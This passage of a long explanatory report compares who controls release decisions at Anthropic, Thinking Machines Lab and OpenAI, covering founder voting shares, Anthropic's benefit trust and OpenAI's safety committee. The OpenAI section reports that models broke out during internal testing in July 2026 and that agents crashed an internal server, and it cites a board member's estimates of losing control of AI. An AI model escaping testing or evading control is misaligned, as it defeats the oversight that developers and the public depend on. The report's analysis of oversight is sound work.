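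The Class F share also lets the founders veto charter amendments. An amendment normally needs a majority of all the votes that shareholders could cast, so none can pass if the Founder LLC opposes it. The LLC can't pass one alone, because the board must propose it first and the trust has a class vote on changes that would harm its own share. Mowshowitz writes that the founders and Anthropic's employees, who hold a class of stock that votes on a few matters, could together overrule the trust.

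None of these powers lets four founders acting through the LLC order Anthropic to launch a model or hold it back. But founders do have this power as managers. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide which launches go ahead. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan was taking over as Responsible Scaling Officer from Sam McCandlish, and both men are members of the Founder LLC. If Kaplan still has the job, two of the seven founders make the ordinary release decisions.

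The trust's four directors could still dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive even if all seven founders objected. He would probably remain a director, because the founders' votes are enough to elect him. Zuckerberg is more secure at Meta, because the directors who could dismiss him all depend on his votes for their seats.

### Mira Murati's votes at Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. According to press reports that year, she negotiated special rights both on the board and among the shareholders. As a director, she reportedly had one more vote than all the other directors combined. On a board with four others she would cast five of the nine votes, and she would keep her majority however many directors investors added.

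A majority of the board's votes would give Murati more immediate power than Zuckerberg or the Founder LLC has, because she could outvote all the other directors combined.

The founding team's shares reportedly carried 100 votes each, and the team had authorised Murati to vote them. By the formula above, such shares can outvote all the others if they make up about 1% of the company.

It is unclear whether Murati still has these rights. The reports relied on people familiar with the deal, and no public company document appears to confirm the terms. At least two co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left for OpenAI in January 2026. Shareholders who let someone else vote their shares can usually withdraw that permission unless they agreed to make it irrevocable, so departures could have reduced her shareholder vote. They would not affect her vote as a director unless the charter also changed.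 Later investors may also have negotiated different terms.

### The arguments for and against founder control

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company accept a loss now to pursue a longer-term aim. Holding back a finished model costs revenue, and shareholders who expect to sell within a year have little reason to accept that. If they can replace the board, they can press for an early launch. Anthropic tells investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. As an example, it cites its choice not to build image and video generators, which would have used computing power it wanted for research and safety. The Reuters article also cites the restricted release of Mythos.

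Anthropic did make both decisions, but before the Class F share existed. The decisions suggest that its founders will sometimes give up revenue, but they don't show that the founders needed 50.1% of the vote to do it, since the trust and the absence of public shareholders already protected them. The share may matter more now that thousands of outside investors can buy Anthropic's stock and complain about its price.

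Protection against takeovers is easier to demonstrate. A hostile buyer normally tries to buy enough shares to elect a new board, but someone could buy every Class A share of Anthropic on the market and still have less than half of the general vote. This is a considerable advantage for a company that worries about the wrong people controlling powerful AI. The voting structure does not protect against a buyer the founders welcome, though the board would also have to approve a merger.

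The objection to special voting shares is that they also protect founders who are wrong. At Meta, for example, shareholder activists tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them, according to Reuters. The activists were asking for more caution, but Zuckerberg held about 60% of the votes and could defeat any of their proposals. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. It is impossible to know whether it would have acted sooner if Zuckerberg had held fewer votes, because many large investors might have sided with him.

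Special voting shares protect the founders' judgement whatever it is, which weakens the usual argument that they favour safety because founders care about safety and investors care about speed. Founders who hold these shares can withhold a profitable model without fear of a shareholder revolt, but they can also release a dangerous one if they become less cautious. Anthropic reduces this risk by requiring four of its seven founders to agree and by letting the trust choose most of the board. The four-person rule is a fairly weak protection, since the founders have worked together for years and left OpenAI as a group. The directors chosen by the trust are a stronger protection, as long as they are willing to oppose the people who run the company.

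### What stock returns can show

Founder control has become common among technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to data from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Large investors have campaigned against the practice for years but still buy the shares.

Investors have some financial reason to accept special voting shares. Ritter found that among technology companies listed since 1980, those with more than one class of stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market. Those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

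These figures do not show that special voting shares caused the better returns. Investors are more likely to accept weak voting rights from a company they badly want to own, so the companies that can get such terms may have had better prospects from the start.

Even a causal link would be weak evidence about the safety of release decisions. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect, so it falls after a harmful release only if they expect the company to lose customers, pay damages or face new regulation. Caution can also lower returns, because a company that withholds a dangerous model may lose money if a rival sells a similar one.

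The three-year period also leaves out harms that emerge later. Facebook, as Meta was then called, went public in May 2012, so its entry in a three-year comparison ends in 2015, eleven years before the settlement over children's safety. Very rare disasters are even harder to detect in such data. A company could take a small risk of catastrophe with every launch and still report excellent returns for decades before a catastrophe happened.

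## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) controls the four Anthropic board seats that the founders do not. It has up to five trustees, who hold the Class T share and have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it called the design an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

### Why the trust holds a share

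Because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, directors have few reasons to please anyone else. Customers and suppliers can bargain with Anthropic, but members of the public who never deal with the company cannot, even though one of its models might harm them. Becoming a public benefit corporation allowed Anthropic's directors to consider these people but did not make the directors answerable to them. To address this, Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a shareholder whose job is to look after the public's interests.

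In 2021, Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. Lawyers and academics then spent two years testing the design for weaknesses, and the committee became a trust.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware common law, which means it serves an aim. In most private trusts, trustees instead hold property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. The Trust's aim is the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances that benefit against the other interests a public benefit corporation has to weigh.

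No beneficiary can sue to enforce the trust, so someone else must be able to. The trust agreement reportedly gives that right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. This is awkward because the trust is meant to restrain the company and its investors, yet they could sue the trustees for neglecting shareholders' interests. A member of the public who thought the trustees were too timid probably could not sue.

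### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures. Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, trustees serve for one year and elect their own successors.

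Only Shah, who chairs the trust, remains from that group. The other members in October 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist. The fifth seat had been empty since August (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

One-year terms make it easy for the trustees to drop a colleague who does little work. They also let a majority drop a trustee who disagrees with them, simply by waiting for the term to end. Neither shareholders nor the public vote on the replacement.

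Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced Bernanke's appointment in July. They therefore do not gain financially when the share price rises. Anthropic's 2023 description gives no figure for their pay.

A ban on owning Anthropic shares does not stop a trustee from having something to gain from the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, joined the trust in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and left in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did the company any favours as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who could offer it.

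The trust has also lost its best-known specialist in AI safety, Christiano. Mowshowitz writes that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The description fits the four current trustees, whose careers have been in global health, national security, economics and physics. Their lack of AI safety expertise may matter little when they choose directors, which mostly requires good judgement about people, but it matters more when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires them to approve a Risk Report, because they must then assess technical claims about a model. They can request an outside review, but they still have to decide whose assessment to accept.

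### From one board seat to four

The trust's power over the board grew in stages. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to two and then three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Each step depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised, but Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years regardless.

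Anthropic said it chose the delay because a young company works best with few people to consult, and outside checks become more important as the company's effects on the world grow. The gradual start also gave it time to correct mistakes in an untested structure.

In 2024, the trust elected its first director to Anthropic's board, the software entrepreneur Jay Kreps. The board later grew to seven, and on 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given directors elected by the trust a majority. That majority ended when Kreps resigned on 22 May. According to Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, his departure left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders.

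The trust had still not replaced Kreps by 7 October, when loops described the board:

| Director | Who fills the seat since the listing | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | General vote, which the founders control | Chief executive |
| Daniela Amodei | General vote | President and chair of the board |
| Yasmin Razavi | General vote | Originally elected by investors |
| Reed Hastings | Trust | Lead independent director, co-founder of Netflix |
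| Chris Liddell | Trust | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Trust | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vacant | Trust | Kreps's former seat |

The empty seat mattered because the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If the board had split three to three over whether to launch a model, Dario Amodei could have made the decision. He could hardly have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied motion to dismiss him would have failed anyway. For at least four and a half months, the directors elected by the trust were not a majority of the board, although the trust had the right to elect one.

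Investors also used to limit what the trust's directors could do. According to loops, earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors to approve certain decisions listed in a secret agreement. On a board of seven, 61% means five directors, one more than the trust elects. The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 dropped this rule.

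According to KSL, two of the trust's choices, Liddell and Narasimhan, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October. This puts people the founders cannot remove in charge of the subject the trust was created to watch. But directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and must use their own judgement even when the trustees who elected them disagree.

### What the trust cannot do

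The Class T share gives the trust no vote on other matters put to shareholders generally and no claim on Anthropic's profits. According to Popular AI, the prospectus also states that the trust and its trustees have no authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. In 2023, Anthropic had said only that it did not "expect" the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, without ruling it out.

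The trust can block a few important decisions, such as Risk Reports that need its approval and charter amendments that would harm its own share, but it can override an ordinary launch only indirectly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the trust more broadly as able to block important decisions. It appeared on 22 October 2026, four days before Anthropic published its prospectus.

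The Class T share entitles the trustees to notice of actions that could significantly change Anthropic or its business. loops gives two examples from the charter: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice would give the trustees time to talk to their directors, or replace them, before such a deal closed.

A normal launch might not trigger this notice, because Anthropic does not transfer a model to anyone when customers send requests to it on computers that Anthropic controls. The trustees would hear about such a launch in other ways. They advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, according to Kahn, and they receive the Risk Reports, though only after managers have decided what to do.

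The trust probably cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit either, although a small pension fund could. Delaware law requires a minimum stake for such a lawsuit, and the trust falls far short of it. It owns one share out of roughly 17 billion, with no economic rights that would give the share a market value.

### The employees' vote and the contested seat

When Anthropic listed its shares, it also authorised Class E stock for employees other than the co-founders. These shares have no economic value and vote only on what Anthropic calls "certain limited matters" on the cover of its prospectus. An employee who joins a rival loses them, according to Rijo.

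Those limited matters appear to include a check on the trust, since Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it. One rule that would have this effect concerns a single designated seat among the trust's four. If the board's nominating committee could refuse the trust's candidate for that seat and refer the dispute to a vote of the Class E shares, the employees would decide who controlled the board:

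| Situation | Seats held by the trust's choices | Seats held by the founders' choices | Seats in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust fills all four of its seats | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| One of the trust's seats is empty | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Employees decide a dispute over one seat | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Under such a rule, the trust and the founders could each be sure of three seats, and the founders would need the employees' support to get a fourth. Even a refusal that the employees later overturned would help the founders temporarily, because the seat would presumably stay empty during the dispute and the trust would lack a majority.

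Much would then depend on who sits on the nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. If the trust's directors made up most of the committee, the founders could not start a dispute without the support of at least one of them.

It is hard to guess how employees would vote. They work for the founders, and many presumably admire them. But many also joined Anthropic because they worry about dangerous AI, and they might side with the trust in a dispute over a reckless launch. They could easily side against the trust if the dispute were about whether it was holding the company back for no good reason.

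These counts also assume that directors vote with whoever put them on the board. Hastings has run a large public company and might back Dario Amodei on a commercial question, and Razavi might side with the trust's directors on a risky one. Whoever controls a seat could replace its director after a disagreement, but that control is a weaker guide to how the director would vote.

### Is the trust powerless?

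Well before Anthropic went public, critics argued that the trust might have little real power. They pointed out that its governing agreements were secret and that a shareholder majority of undisclosed size could change its powers. They also complained that the trust was slow to appoint directors and that the company had chosen its first members. Anthropic's 2026 filings address some of these criticisms better than others.

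#### Secret agreements

The complaint that the trust's rules were secret was fair until late October 2026. On 7 October, loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, which sets out what the trustees may do and who can change their powers. Two weeks later, Bilanz still described the rules as undisclosed. On 26 October, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, along with the agreement for the founders' company, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and five charter and bylaw documents, according to Rijo's list of the exhibits.

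Rijo's list does not name the "Voting Agreement" mentioned in the charter that loops read. The charter implies that the trust is a party to this agreement, which could require it to choose directors in a particular way and so greatly weaken its power over the board. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the company lists its shares, so this one may no longer exist, or the stockholders' agreement may have replaced it. Anthropic could settle the question by stating whether any contract restricts how the trust votes its share.

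#### The shareholders' override

In 2023, Anthropic disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not publish the required percentage, but wrote that it would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the design and the stakes would be higher.

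However, loops found no such override in the charter of September 2026. Under the charter, the Class T share can be converted into ordinary stock, but only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders agree.

Both accounts can be correct, because the charter determines what the Class T share can do, while the trust agreement determines who controls the share and on what terms. Shareholders who could rewrite the trust agreement might replace the trustees or tell them how to vote without amending the charter. Any override must therefore be in the trust's own documents, as loops concludes, and someone who reads only the charter may overestimate how secure the trust is.

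The founders' special voting share makes the details of the override more important than they were in 2023. At that time, a large supermajority would have required agreement among many separate investors. The founders now have about 57.5% of the general vote if they vote together. If the override counts those votes, they would need surprisingly little help to reach some common thresholds. The percentages in the first column are examples, not Anthropic's terms:

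| Supermajority required | Support the founders would need from all other votes |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 22% |
| 75% | 41% |
| 85% | 65% |

If the override counts shares by economic ownership and leaves out the founders' special share, the founders have only about 10%, while Amazon and Google together have 28%. The two investors could then block any change that required 75%, and the founders would need their support to weaken the trust.

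The most important terms to check in the trust agreement are therefore the percentage threshold and which shares count towards it. An 85% threshold would protect the trust strongly under the second method and noticeably less under the first.

Some kind of override is reasonable, because otherwise five trustees who choose their own successors could damage the company for years and nobody could stop them. But the trust has to be hardest to change when it is most inconvenient to shareholders, because that is when it would be serving its purpose.

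#### Slow appointments

The trust has been slow to appoint directors. It was originally supposed to elect its first in 2023, but Kreps did not join until 2024. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, about seventeen months before the four-year deadline Anthropic had promised to meet. The trust then left Kreps's seat empty for months while Anthropic prepared for one of the largest stock market listings in history.

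Finding a suitable director can take a long time, particularly since many qualified people work for Anthropic's competitors or customers, and loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest. But the trust's main power is to fill four board seats, and during a long vacancy in one of them, its appointees lack the majority that the four seats were supposed to secure.

#### Who chose the trustees

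Anthropic's board, which included Dario and Daniela Amodei, chose the first five trustees. Four of them have since left, and under the trust's rules the trustees, not the company, chose their replacements. The founders' direct influence has therefore declined.

Some indirect influence probably remains. The first trustees chose the next ones, and people tend to pick successors who think as they do. Shah has been a trustee throughout. This suggests that the trustees are unlikely to be people who think Anthropic should not be building powerful AI at all. It is a weak reason to call the trust powerless, since a trustee chosen by a founder can turn out to be quite independent.

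The trustees also comment publicly on the company. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary of about two pages from the trust. It follows Anthropic's assessment of its own progress on five goals, such as solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely. Delaware law does not require Anthropic to include the commentary. A critical commentary could embarrass managers without the disruption of replacing directors, though the trustees, who pick most of the board, get only about two pages a year in a report the company itself publishes.

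The trust is not known to have removed a director or forced Anthropic to change a release decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is because managers respected the trustees' wishes in advance, because the trustees agreed with the managers, or because the trustees were reluctant to challenge them. The filings show that the trust has substantial legal power over the board, but only a serious disagreement would reveal whether the trustees are willing to use it.

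### If one of the special shares disappears

The Class T share has no expiry date, as Lichtenberg notes, whereas the founders' Class F share ends once too few members remain in the company that holds it. Anthropic's structure is therefore likely to become more favourable to the trust over time. The likely results of losing either share are:

| Shares that remain | Who elects the three general seats | Who elects the trust's four seats |
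|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class T | Founders | Trust |
| Class T only | Public shareholders | Trust |
| Class F only | Founders | Probably the founders |
| Neither | Public shareholders | Probably public shareholders |

The last column assumes that the general shareholder vote would fill the four seats if the Class T share no longer existed, which is the normal rule when no special class elects a director.

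If only the Class F share ends, the trust will be by far the most powerful shareholder. Public shareholders will elect three directors, who can't outvote the trust's four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic at that point, though it would do so through its directors and still have no authority to manage the company itself.

Anthropic's board will then also become staggered, with its seven directors probably split into groups of three, two and two. If the trust's directors are part of this rotation, the trust could fill only some of its seats at each annual election. Its power to remove directors would then matter more, because it could use that power between elections.

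Losing the Class T share while the Class F share remains would affect the balance of power most seriously. The founders could probably fill all seven seats, and the directors who can now dismiss Dario Amodei would depend on his and his colleagues' votes. This gives the founders a possible reason to want the trust gone, whether or not they would ever act on it, and makes the override in the trust agreement especially important.

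Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission gets hold of the Class T share. According to the prospectus passages that KSL quotes, the directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". But those provisions let the directors decide how to balance profit against the public good, so a hostile owner of the share could choose four directors who would balance them very differently.

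## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its safety committee

OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, and owns more than a fifth of it. A committee of the Foundation's board can also stop a model's release directly. This gives the Foundation more formal power than Anthropic's trust, but nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company board they are meant to control.

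### What the restructuring changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board managed the subsidiary, and any profits above a cap on investors' returns belonged to the nonprofit. In 2023 the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to let a public benefit corporation run the business while the nonprofit funded charitable work in health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, was already reviewing the company's plans. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control after Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed it to do so. The restructuring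 took effect on 28 October 2025.

The following comparison comes from the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign of lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee who opposed the change.

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | A minority shareholder's rights | Appoints all directors and can block safety decisions |
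| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares later |

OpenAI said it made the change because it needed a structure that could raise capital and attract staff. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* explains that the new structure also left the company free to go public and make deals with new partners. Investors now hold ordinary stock whose value can rise without limit.

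### A quarter of the shares and every board seat

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. If those shares had elected the directors in the usual way, Microsoft alone could have outvoted the Foundation.

The OpenAI Foundation holds special voting shares called Class N stock, which are unrelated to the non-voting Anthropic shares of the same name. As long as the Foundation keeps them, only its board can appoint the company's directors. The Foundation could sell nearly all its other stock and still appoint every director.

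The 26% figure is probably out of date, although Stokel-Walker still used it in November 2026. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new money. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion, if investors received new shares for the whole amount. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer percentage. By December it was seeking up to $20 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Raising the full $20 billion would reduce the stake to about 21.9%.

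The power over directors had not changed by September 2026. The Foundation can remove any director, but the company's shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote, which descriptions often omit. Not For Private Gain found this rule in the company's certificate of incorporation.

The size of the Foundation's stake does matter here, because its ordinary shares count against a removal. The table shows how much of the other stock would have to vote for removal if the Foundation opposed it, assuming that every share has one vote and that the two-thirds rule counts all shares:

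| Foundation's stake | Support needed from all other shares |
|---|---|
| 26% (October 2025) | 90% |
| 22.3% (estimate after March 2026) | 86% |
| 21.9% (after a further $20 billion) | 85% |

Investors would need to be almost unanimous to remove directors. Even then, they could remove only three of the nine in a year, and the Foundation would choose the replacements. Investors therefore cannot use this power to take over the board, though the threat of removal could make a director more reluctant to anger large investors.

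### The agreements with two attorneys general

In agreements with the two state officials who oversee it as a charity, OpenAI also promised to preserve these powers. The terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are nearly the same as Jennings's terms in Delaware.

The company needs the Foundation's written approval for several major actions, including changing its mission, selling material assets and amending its charter in ways that would specifically harm the Class N stock. It must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. Most of its directors must be independent, although the company's board decides who qualifies.

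Under the agreements, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. Unlike in other decisions, they may not consider shareholders' financial interests at all. An investor could hardly sue them for ignoring the cost of a safety delay, since the charter requires them to ignore it.

The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety issue. It covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. Suppose managers want to bring a launch forward by two weeks to beat a competitor. They could call this a commercial decision about timing, while someone worried about unfinished tests would call it a safety decision. If the directors accept the managers' description, they can take profit into account.

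#### How long the promises last

The California agreement has no end date, and ending it requires written consent from both sides. But the Foundation can appoint directors only while it holds the Class N stock, and its own board decides whether to give up the stock.

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that materially weakens its special Class N shares, but it does not need permission from the attorney general, Rob Bonta. He or a successor could use that time to ask a court to intervene, arguing that the Foundation's directors were betraying the mission. The promises about the Safety and Security Committee do not depend on the Class N shares, so they should remain in force even if those shares cease to exist.

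#### Who can enforce them

Bonta's office can take a dispute over the California agreement to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Members of the public are not parties to the California agreement and would have to persuade one of these officials to act, though they have less recourse with Anthropic's trust.

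Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also intervene if the Safety and Security Committee approved a dangerous model for commercial reasons. This power is considerable in principle, but it would be difficult to prove why committee members did not object, and the model would probably be in use by then. The campaign therefore wants the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasoning in writing whenever it makes an important decision.

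### Who has the last word on a release

The SSC can require changes to a model's safeguards, or halt its release, even if the model meets all of OpenAI's risk thresholds. Those thresholds, set out in the company's Preparedness Framework, cover only catastrophic dangers. But Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, said in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that the committee was concerned with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and the article's examples include a chatbot that damages people's mental health. The committee could stop such a chatbot even if it passed every test for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

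Accounts of who makes the final decision seem to conflict. The Delaware Department of Justice calls the safety committee "a critical decision maker", and under the California agreement the committee is to have "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety. Stokel-Walker, however, reports that the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the committee can intervene.

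Both descriptions are partly right. Altman, the chief executive, approves launches, and the committee has no evident power to order one. But if the committee halts a launch, he cannot overrule it without breaking OpenAI's agreements with the two states.

It is less clear whether a launch can go ahead if the committee says nothing. An "approval right" suggests that managers need the committee's consent, while a power to halt suggests that they may proceed unless it objects. The answer should be in the contract between the Foundation and the company, or in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 that set out the committee's authority, but neither document is public. Kolter has testified that the committee sometimes asked for more data "prior to final review" and that this delayed models, which suggests that in practice managers wait for the committee.

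The Foundation's board can presumably override the committee indirectly, by changing its members. The California agreement protects the committee's authority better than it protects its membership. It bars the committee's chair from being a director of the company but sets no such condition for the other members.

### Whether the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has used its power comes from Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he told the court, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He added that requests for information had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back.

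This shows that the committee has affected release decisions. It does not show what would happen if the committee and Altman disagreed, since managers accepted both requests. They may have agreed because they knew the committee could order a delay, or because the delays were short and did the company little harm. The published excerpts do not identify the models or give the length of the delays, and no formal order to halt a release appears to be public.

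OpenAI's public announcements have not clarified the committee's role either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the August slowdown to the company, and CBS News later did the same for the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out during internal testing, so a power to stop releases would have come too late. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can act only on what it knows. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation.

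In October 2026 the committee received a further warning from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety and alignment staff. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If they are right, a part-time committee will find it harder to learn about problems that managers have not reported.

### How independent the Foundation is

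The SSC has become more independent since OpenAI created it. OpenAI (2024) announced the first version in May 2024. It could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was a member. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an oversight body without him. The Decoder listed its members as Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

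#### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter were also directors of the company. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success aligned. This argument has some merit, because a separate board might know too little about the company to supervise it well.

But the overlap also means that when the Foundation's directors vote on dismissing the company's directors, most of them are voting on their own seats. With Paul Christiano, who joined later that month, the Foundation has eleven directors. A majority is six, so the two who are not on the company's board would need the votes of at least four who are. Altman also has a vote on the Foundation's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as largely deferring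 to him, a judgement about their character that outsiders cannot easily check.

The Class N stock could even protect the company's leaders from outside pressure. The campaign Not For Private Gain argues that if the Foundation's directors are mainly loyal to the company, the Foundation's special powers mostly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering such powers as a defence against a takeover by Musk.

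Six of the ten directors also have business ties to OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain. Altman, one of the six, has invested in some of OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's Quora is a major customer. OpenAI could still count all six except Altman as independent under the California agreement, because the company's board makes that judgement. The ties do not prove that any director has put business first.

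The Foundation also has a financial interest, because it will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise from the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the SSC towards speed. The rule about considering only the mission should prevent that, but a Foundation director could sincerely believe that a richer charity will do more for humanity.

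The committee also seems short of staff. In September 2026 there was no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help oversee the company, and it had not appointed a chief executive. The California agreement requires the company to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Any shortage is therefore partly that board's choice. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

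#### Paul Christiano's appointment

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. On 9 September 2026 he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the Foundation announced that he would be only a non-voting observer there. Kolter is also a non-voting observer, so both can hear the directors' discussions without owing duties to the company's shareholders.

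The appointment gives the Foundation a second director who serves only on its board, which OpenAI had promised Delaware and California it would have by late October 2026. It clearly meets Delaware's version of the promise. California's version requires "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was a director when the parties signed in 2025, Christiano does not qualify.

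In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI systems could soon automate AI research, that progress might then accelerate enormously, and that people could permanently lose control of the resulting systems. He put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion", including by slowing development where necessary.

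Christiano also wrote that joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour they can verify. He is right to caution against reading too much into his appointment. He has expertise and is evidently willing to disagree, but he has one vote. If the other four members are unchanged, three of the committee's five members still sit on the company's board and can outvote Kolter and Christiano.

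#### Ellen Aprill's doubts

Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that the 2025 settlement protects the mission better than OpenAI's earlier proposal did. She worries about the directors who sit on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also said that outsiders can hardly judge how well such a company is governed when it has to publish so little.

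OpenAI addresses the first concern mainly through Kolter's and Christiano's separate positions. This is a real improvement on having only one separate director, and it gives the committee two members with technical knowledge and no duty to investors. The other nine directors' positions are unchanged. OpenAI could easily do much more to reduce secrecy by publishing the committee's contract and the 2024 resolution, perhaps with commercial details removed.

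### Musk's lawsuit

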